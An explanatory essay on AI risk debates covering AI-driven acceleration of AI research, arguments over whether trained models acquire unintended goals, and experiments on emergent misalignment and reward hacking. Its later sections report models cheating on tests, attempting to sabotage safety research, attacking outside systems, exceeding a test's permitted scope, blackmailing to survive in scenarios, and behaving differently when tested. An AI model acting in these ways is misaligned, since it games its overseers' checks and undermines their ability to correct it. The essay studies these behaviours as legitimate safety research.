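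The split between company researchers and academics could reflect better information inside the companies, self-selection or incentives, and the interviews can't separate these. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Academics said their profession rewards scepticism, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and more sceptical ones added that companies have investors to impress.

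We also can't infer from the 20 out of 25 what share of practitioners are worried. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through recommendations from other interviewees. The interviews are more useful as a record of what people said would change their minds. One participant named AI that made researchers ten times as productive. Many named AI that could complete longer tasks, such as a project that would take a person 40 hours. A year later, researchers were seriously measuring both.

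### How much research AI already does

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, because it has published the most about its own research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company estimated its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The rise is more informative than the 26% figure, because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and people still supervised the work.

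Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. The Next Web reported the company's figure in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Infobae reported in October 2026 that a securities filing had put the share above 90% for September. This doesn't mean AI does 90% of the research, because a programmer who used to write all the code might now spend the day deciding what to build and checking the result, and that work could still limit how fast the research goes.

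The quantity of code is slightly better evidence. By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were each adding about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much faster research was going. If engineers had spent half their time on other work that was just as necessary and couldn't be sped up, even instant coding would only have doubled their output. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that other work limited them less than that. But when code becomes easier to write, people also write more of it for less valuable purposes. One commenter said that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

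Choosing what to do next is closer to the core of research. In an internal experiment reported by The Next Web, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents at OpenAI completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks deep learning research could speed up like an avalanche around 2027.

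Controlled trials are the natural way to check such figures, but they have become harder to run as AI has improved. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. By February 2026, METR had data suggesting that newer AI did speed programmers up (METR 2026), but the trial had become unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Those who dropped out or held back tasks were probably the ones who benefited most from AI.

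The remaining evidence comes from surveys, which the 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust. In spring 2026, staff at Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of the company's risk reports was weak evidence, partly because its sample was small and because of how it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that the fourfold figure, if true, would lead its author to expect powerful AI far sooner.

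Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI must raise research productivity for the acceleration to sustain itself in the model. A 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI ability, so each point takes a gain of about 15%. If λ/β is 1, a 15% gain in software takes 15% more research effort. An AI system that scores one point higher must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

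Anthropic's best public model at the time was 16 points better than the one it had when it released its coding agent in February 2025. Even if the fourfold figure were right, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the return per point seemed to be rising.

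### Whether progress has doubled

Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considerably strengthened the case for acceleration. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

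The doubling is uncertain. The increase ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when the team included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning that persuaded the team.

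Public scores point the same way, but less strongly. In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the capabilities index, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this was roughly four months of progress in one release. A single release can't show that the underlying rate has changed. Epoch AI warns in an analysis of whether capabilities have accelerated that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, so it compares several ways of handling their dates.

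Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if progress really has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

1. A model's ability depends on both software and training computing. If only the software is improving faster, it has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
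2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra's best guess is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the staff reports are unreliable and Cotra assumed the value of σ. A twelvefold gain over 16 points would just meet Cunningham's threshold. But the staff were using internal models that had improved by more than 16 points since early 2025, so the average return per point would still be below 15%.

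The assessment does provide some evidence about the computing bottleneck. In the example with equal weights and an elasticity of one half, no amount of AI labour could make software improve more than twice as fast. A real doubling of overall progress, caused mainly by AI labour, would be at or above that limit and suggest a looser bottleneck than in the example. The lower estimate of 1.4 would be below the limit, because it implies that software is improving only about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

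Faster progress also doesn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic's staff and computing power were still growing, and one large gain from automating code could level off. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on λ and β in the equation, and a year of faster progress is too short to settle that.

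### Patel and Erdil

Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, shortened his AI timelines in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. It did this through persistence and by combining ideas from different fields, without inventing new branches of mathematics. He argues that this limitation matters even less in AI research, because companies mainly care whether a method works. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its main ingredients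 were known before it appeared in 2017, and a friend of his who works in AI thinks someone could have combined them two years earlier.

The analogy is weakest on computing power. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, but a training method that works in a small test may fail in a large model, and finding out can take a great deal. If σ is low, or if most improvements depend on scale, AI could be as good at research as it is at mathematics and still progress much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI might accelerate at coding, mathematics and other easily checked work without improving nearly as fast at everything else. Patel's forecast about AI research could then come true even if his forecast about every field did not.

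Erdil, who took part in the brain-efficiency contest, co-wrote a 2024 survey that found mixed evidence on whether the returns to research were high enough for an intelligence explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%. They agreed that this difference was not huge and that even the lower probability justified a serious plan.

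Patel and Erdil disagree less than the ten years between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 suggest. AI could be better than every expert some time before it does all the work, which may require robots, factories and permission. Erdil's 20% and Patel's expectation for 2030 are easier to compare, and they do conflict.

### Experiments that would narrow the dispute

The most direct test would be to vary labour and computing power separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could randomly give some research teams more staff and others more computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers but much cheaper with AI researchers. They also propose asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

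The survey would not settle much, because no manager could reliably distinguish the effects of doubling the number of researchers. With equal weights, doubling it raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. With a hundred times the labour, research effort doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises thirtyfold if σ is 2. Companies can now run a test close to this by using a hundred times as many AI agents while keeping the total computing for experiments fixed. They would have to count the computing that runs the agents separately, or the test would vary both inputs at once.

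A different experiment would show how strongly progress depends on scale. Researchers could train models of several sizes with the methods of 2020, 2023 and 2026, and measure how much computing each method saved at each size. If recent methods, including ones that AI discovered, saved as much in small models as in large ones, a shortage of chips would be less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

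Companies could also publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on agents. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster while software improves only two or three times as fast as before, returns may already be diminishing sharply, but nobody outside the companies can tell without the spending figures.

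## Whether trained systems acquire goals of their own

Rapid improvement in AI wouldn't by itself cause a catastrophe, so Yudkowsky's argument also needs the premise that AI systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Practitioners reject this premise for different reasons. Some expect AI to have no goals, some expect it to have roughly human ones, and some expect developers to be able to choose its goals.

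In the sense used here, a system has a goal if it steers towards the same result from many starting points and changes its plan when something gets in the way. It doesn't need to feel desire. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, but only within a game of chess.

### Why a trained AI might resist its makers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, set out the current version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book is the closest thing to a canonical statement of the case.

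The argument starts from what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any ability could have almost any goal. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence implies the same thing. Practitioners can accept this without worrying, because a goal can be possible without being one that training tends to produce.

The next premise is that training selects behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever testers rate its answer as helpful. A model whose goal was to help people would score well, but so would one whose goal was to get high ratings or to agree with people. As long as all three give the same answers, training can't favour the one the company hoped for.

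Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar and fat once helped with that. People now satisfy the taste with ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure. According to the online *Resources for Chapter 4*, the book's chapter on the subject, "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers why training wouldn't remove a wrong goal if having one ought to be a disadvantage. In the example of the testers, a wrong goal is no disadvantage until the model meets a situation in which the motives lead to different actions. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will happen as AI gains power, and that its mature preferences will be "practically impossible to predict".

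The last premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps. Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008. An AI with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making money would both do better with more computers, and neither would succeed if someone switched it off or changed its goal.

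Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among nine others. If we assign values to the ten outcomes at random, shutdown is best only one time in ten. With 999 alternatives, it is best one time in a thousand. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in many environments, keeping options open is best for most possible goals.

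This result is about an agent that always picks the best action for a goal drawn at random. Developers don't draw goals at random, and they can reward a model for accepting shutdown as they would for any other behavior. Instrumental convergence is therefore a worry only if training can't reliably produce the goals developers intend. In that case, an AI that outmatched people would have reason to take resources people need, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die as a side effect.

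### Tools, agents and survival

LeCun replies that AI won't try to dominate or preserve itself because engineers design it, whereas animals evolved to compete. This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that AI will have animal instincts, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

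The objection is stronger for a program that answers one question and stops. But companies increasingly sell agents that work towards a result for hours, and developers have a commercial reason to train these agents to persist, because one that dropped its aim at every distraction would be less useful. That doesn't mean the agent will care about anything after the task ends. A coding agent could keep trying until a program works and still have no preference about whether anyone runs the agent again.

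### Minds copied from human writing

Yudkowsky once wrote that two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia. Cannell thinks the variety of possible minds is irrelevant, because developers don't pick one at random. He compares training on the internet to distillation, a standard technique in which engineers train one network to imitate others, using their inputs and outputs. In his view, human writing is the output of human brains, so a model trained on it partly copies human minds.

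Cannell says that he and others used this reasoning to predict, well in advance, that AI would share human quirks. Language models respond to flattery, for example, and early ones struggled with multiplication much as people do. He concludes only that Yudkowsky hasn't shown AI to be misaligned by default, and doesn't claim that these similarities make AI safe.

One reply is that learning to predict people doesn't mean becoming like them, just as an actor can imitate every drunk in a bar without getting drunk. Another, from a commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay, is that the argument about alien preferences is a red herring, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be very dangerous.

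The reply that matters most for current systems is that training continues after imitation. Companies first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. At this stage it often has no human example to copy. If an unusual method earns more reward than a human one, training makes the model more likely to use the unusual method. Copying people therefore gives a model a starting point but doesn't determine what it will pursue after further training. Cannell made his argument in 2023, when reinforcement learning was a smaller part of the process.

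Researchers can measure how far such training moves a model from its human starting point. Cannell's argument would hold up if models still behaved in recognisably human ways after a great deal of this training.

### Evolution and gradient descent

The researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who reject Yudkowsky's pessimism, argue that developers have far more control over AI than evolution had over people. Developers train deep-learning models with gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each of a model's numbers would reduce the model's errors, then adjusts all the numbers slightly.

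Evolution could change a brain only through its genes, whereas gradient descent acts on every connection in a neural network. Barnett and colleagues point out that the genome holds far less information than the brain and nothing that a person learns in life. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10¹⁵ bits that Cannell estimates an adult brain's synapses store.

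Critics of the analogy therefore prefer to compare training with learning during a lifetime. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that human values form by a fairly simple process, much like the one behind today's deep learning. Barnett and colleagues argue that "you do get what you train for". They give the example of a child who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, and who will very probably come to agree.

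Natural selection couldn't simply make our ancestors want reproductive fitness, because they had no concept of it. But a model trained on a large part of human writing already has some concept of honesty or kindness, and further training might tie its behaviour to that concept.

Pope uses people's taste for ice cream to argue that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. People like ice cream because eating it set off their reward system, and without that reward they wouldn't have learned to seek it. One commenter asked whether this amounted to advising developers to use the true reward function. Pope had already conceded that avoiding bad rewards isn't easy, especially when developers use a second model to give the rewards and don't know exactly which actions it rewards.

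Christiano has suggested that AI training is closer to animal breeding than to natural selection. He argued that humans bred for friendliness and docility would plausibly be friendly at today's level of human ability, and perhaps well beyond it. A defender of the book answered that breeders start with a dog or a human whose main traits are already fixed, which limits how much they can change it. AI developers have no such starting point, although a model trained on human text may come close to one.

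The critics are right that evolution is a poor guide to how precisely developers can shape a model. But developers who can precisely control a network's numbers still have to work out what to reward. Barnett and colleagues themselves list reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, among the most plausible future risks. In a well-known case from 2016, developers wanted an AI to finish a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to go round in circles collecting bonus points without ever finishing.

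### What the views predict

These positions are easier to test once each has a result that would embarrass it.

| View | What it expects of trained systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a tool without drives | They do the task and stop at its limits | Long, harmful plans that nobody requested |
| Training copies human minds | Their faults follow human patterns and depend on what actions mean to people | Aims with no human counterpart that grow with reinforcement learning |
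| Developers have close control | Narrow training changes narrow behaviour | Narrow training that changes behaviour everywhere |
| Goals will be alien | They behave well in training and pursue strange aims once they have more power | Intended goals that survive heavy training and large increases in power |

The last row is the hardest to check because its main prediction is about systems more powerful than today's. Barnett and colleagues object that the theory makes no testable predictions about current ones. Yudkowsky and Soares cite current evidence in the book's online appendix, including models that cheated at coding tasks, flattered users or, in an invented scenario, let a person die rather than be replaced. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour, and that the chatbot Grok, for example, was copying something people had written when it praised Hitler.

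### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In the best-known experiment, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help, and the example answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Unexpectedly, it also gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers had first reported this effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

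The control experiments by Betley and colleagues are more informative than the percentages. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The insecurity of the code alone therefore can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depends on the intention the answers imply. Someone who secretly gives a stranger faulty code is probably malicious, and the model seems to have learned to act like such a person in general.

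That explanation fits Cannell's view well. The models used a human association between one bad act and a bad character, and they answered like villains in human stories. Other researchers have found features inside models that correspond to a misaligned persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly claims in its title that the persona predates the extra training.

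The result is some evidence against the view that developers have close control over their models, because training the models in one habit led them to say and do harmful things across many subjects. However, it gives little support to Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of an AI with a secret aim. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed", since the models weren't working towards anything.

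A related experiment showed that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can copy a trait that no human reader could see in the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. This doesn't show that human text passes on human motives in the same way, because the effect depends on both models starting from the same or a very similar network, and people and language models have no such shared starting point.

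### Attempts to repeat the result

The effect is real but much less widespread than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models from four families. They used 240 unfinished sentences instead of eight questions, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They compared a version of each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, and trained every model twice with different random starting conditions.

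Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned once. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that Betley and colleagues had chosen their eight questions partly because the answers were interesting. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on those eight questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

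They also found that stopping training early could avoid the problem, because the models usually learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour changed. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, the last safe version had already learned at least 90% of the task. Betley and colleagues had been pessimistic about early stopping because a 32-billion-parameter model they studied kept improving at the task after its alignment had begun to change. The two studies used different models and tests, so a developer would have to check each case.

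If larger models are more susceptible to misalignment, the problem could get worse as future systems grow. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship across eight open models and thirteen sets of training data, though deception increased fairly consistently. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a study of smaller models would miss a threshold at 200 billion parameters. With only two consistent cases, the apparent threshold could also be chance.

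*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a more basic doubt by concluding that some apparent misalignment may come from quirks of the data and the tests. Its experiments produced misalignment, but seemingly minor features of the training data strongly influenced the results. A small number of good examples appeared to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but no longer did so when the researchers made the good and bad examples more alike in form.

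This fragility can be reassuring, since a fault that a few examples can remove is easy to repair. It can also be worrying, because developers will find it hard to predict which training is safe if small, apparently harmless differences in data can change a model's character.

### When cheating spreads

No company would deliberately train a product on insecure code, but reward hacking arises in ordinary training. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in coding exercises went on to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety research. They also reported that describing the cheating as acceptable during training largely prevented the other misbehavior.

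Jose and Stastny (2026) independently replicated the main result in *Shallow Beliefs*, using Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and told it about ways to cheat. They trained it five times, then put the trained models through an automated audit and two invented office scenarios, including one in which the model could frame a colleague for misconduct to get a bigger role. Models that had learned to cheat scored clearly higher for misalignment than models trained on a version of the exercise in which cheating was impossible.

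In another set of runs, researchers told the models that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models also cheated, but they scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never cheated. As with the insecure code, the effect depended on what the act meant in context. However, Jose and Stastny cite an earlier replication in which the same kind of instruction brought no measurable benefit.

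Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same lesson in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this opinion and defended it in debate. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, while the five runs without the documents scored from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance that the four runs with them would have the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

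This is some of the best evidence for the premise that training selects behaviour without determining motives. The model gave the right answers about its beliefs, but those answers poorly predicted how further training would change it. However, the evidence comes from one model of moderate size, and the documents made that model somewhat more misaligned on one test before it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny could also steer later behaviour as they wanted when the documents taught a new association instead of contradicting an old one, so developers have some influence over the outcome.

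The largest experiment comes from Anthropic. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude Opus-class model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model attacked outside systems to steal the answers, even after describing one target as real. The original model never did this. The trained model's written reasoning expressed a strong desire for a high score.

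The model carried out long sequences of harmful actions in pursuit of a result, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it is a tool that stops at the limits of its task. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no bad action would raise its score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task it was working on.

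So the model had acquired a goal, but one that ended with the task, and it showed little sign of the convergent drives that make an unlimited goal dangerous. A system whose only goal is its current score gains nothing from influencing what happens to it afterwards, so the experiment was a weak test of instrumental convergence. It is still evidence against the idea that intense reward hacking automatically turns a model into a general schemer. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work in which two smaller models, both versions of Qwen3, learned reward hacking and showed little or no wider misalignment.

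### A fault fixed or a warning

Evidence of misbehaviour seldom changes people's minds about the future. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic has since found that the biased reasoning behind such behaviour declined across successive models, but also that its checks before release had given no warning.

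Optimists think engineers can find and reduce faults in AI systems, as they did with cars and planes. Barnett and colleagues note that such repairs made language models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody had solved alignment in general. They expect this to continue because power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be difficult to switch off but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range in which people can still correct them.

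Yudkowsky and Soares think repairs of this kind provide little evidence about the case that matters, an AI that can overpower people. Its makers can test ideas and recover from mistakes before it gains that power, but afterwards their methods have to work on the first try. Gaining power gradually doesn't remove this difficulty if the system behaves well only while people can correct it.

Both sides expect companies to find and fix faults in weak systems, so each repair is only weak evidence for either view. Suppose the optimistic view gives a 95% chance that a company will fix a particular fault, and the pessimistic view gives 80%. Someone who thought the two views equally likely would, after seeing the repair, give the optimistic view only about a 54% chance of being right. A failure would be much stronger evidence, favouring the pessimistic view by four to one.

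Developers fix the faults their tests reveal, so the faults that remain are disproportionately ones those tests miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also notes that models sometimes detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The institute now builds more realistic settings, such as a simulated coding job inside an AI company, so that good behaviour in tests better predicts how models behave in real use.

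### METR's review

Companies have to judge the danger of their models before researchers resolve any of this. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers newer and more capable models. It argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but acknowledges that this experience would be a poor guide if a model's abilities and tendencies changed suddenly with scale, which it says might happen.

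In METR's October review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and relied much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

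Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers couldn't do the kind of inspection that would show whether the models have hidden goals, so their judgement is about the quality of Anthropic's evidence.

Both sides can accept this conclusion, but it offers little reassurance about later models. Risk that is low because models have limited ability stays low only until that ability improves, and Anthropic's models appear to be improving about twice as fast as before. If the risk were low because the models were aligned, it might stay low in more capable models.

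### Which experiments can tell the views apart

Chatbots' friendliness in daily use is consistent with both views. Barnett and colleagues treat it as evidence of good character, and compare anyone who suspects otherwise to a person who thinks a colleague's home-made cookies might be poisoned. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies trained the models to sound friendly, so the models would sound that way whatever their goals were. The cookie comparison leaves out this training, since nobody has spent months rewarding the colleague for looking generous.

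Scenarios in which a model blackmails somebody to survive are only a little better as evidence. They show that a model can find and carry out such a plan, but they can't easily show whether it cares about surviving or is continuing a story the way human stories usually go.

Experiments that change only the meaning of an action are much better at distinguishing between these views. When training on the same insecure code or cheating has different effects depending on whether the instructions permit it, human concepts are clearly shaping what the model learns. Cannell's view predicts this, whereas an account based only on which actions earn reward doesn't. The results also count against the strongest claims about control, because developers who overlook the meaning of what they reward can cause changes they didn't intend.

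Researchers could check whether reinforcement learning gradually removes that human influence by giving copies of one model increasing amounts of this training and running the same tests on each copy. If permission to cheat protected lightly trained copies but not heavily trained ones, Cannell's argument would apply less and less to the systems companies are building. If it protected both, the comparison with distillation would look much stronger.

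Testing for instrumental convergence requires a different experiment. Researchers could train copies of a model on harmless tasks that last an hour, a day or several weeks, never reward any copy for staying switched on, and compare how each responds when someone interrupts its work. If resistance increased with the length of the task, that would be the first good sign of the effect in ordinary training. If the copies trained on the longest tasks accepted interruption as readily as the others, that would be evidence for LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to survive, provided the models hadn't recognised the test.

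## What resolved forecasts show

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a prediction about weaker systems that could turn out to be wrong, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They argue that a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable", since nobody could discover a mistake in it before superintelligence existed. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw language models nor expected AI with today's abilities to be easy to make friendly, and have treated each surprise as compatible with their theory after it happened.

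### Predictions that could count against each side

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence, and that Yudkowsky had answered this demand years ago. A claim can be correct even when nobody can test it. In about 100 billion years, for example, every galaxy outside our local group will probably have faded from view. Anyone alive then who believed in billions of other galaxies would be right, but would have no observations to support the belief and little reason to be confident in it. Barnett and colleagues object to such unsupported confidence.

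Another defender points out that a prediction helps us choose between theories only if they differ on it. People who expected capable, goal-directed AI within their lifetimes risked being wrong, because many others expected no such AI, or expected a collection of separate tools. Their theory lacks a distinctive prediction only when compared with that of opponents who also expected capable agents but think they will be harmless. If those two theories make the same predictions about everything before the final outcome, neither is more testable than the other.

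That is right about comparisons, but a theory can also be so vague that nothing would contradict it. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this when they expect AI to behave well while weak and then develop preferences nobody can predict.

The alternative from Barnett and colleagues has a similar weakness. In their view, an AI's faults are human ones, but people have misbehaved in so many ways that it is hard to think of any AI misbehaviour that wouldn't fit. They also make a real prediction, that people will still be able to correct AI as it gains power, but if it is wrong, people may find out only by losing control.

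Yudkowsky has named events that would count against part of his view. In a comment on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he listed events he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, including a $10 trillion training run and a doubling of the world economy within some four-year period before the world ends. Growth that fast with people still in charge would be good evidence for a gradual takeoff. Christiano was happy to bet on it, but Yudkowsky could win only shortly before the end of the world, when too little time remained for the economy to double. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore fairer as a criticism of Yudkowsky's claims about AI's goals than of his claims about how fast AI will advance.

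### What forecasters expected of AI

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are much easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts in these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

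The table shows the probability each group assigned to four AI results before they occurred. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
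| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters also forecast scores that were too low in that experiment, and results on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of what they had thought possible.

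Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. In climate technology, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts in each field expected faster progress in it than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two crude rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue.

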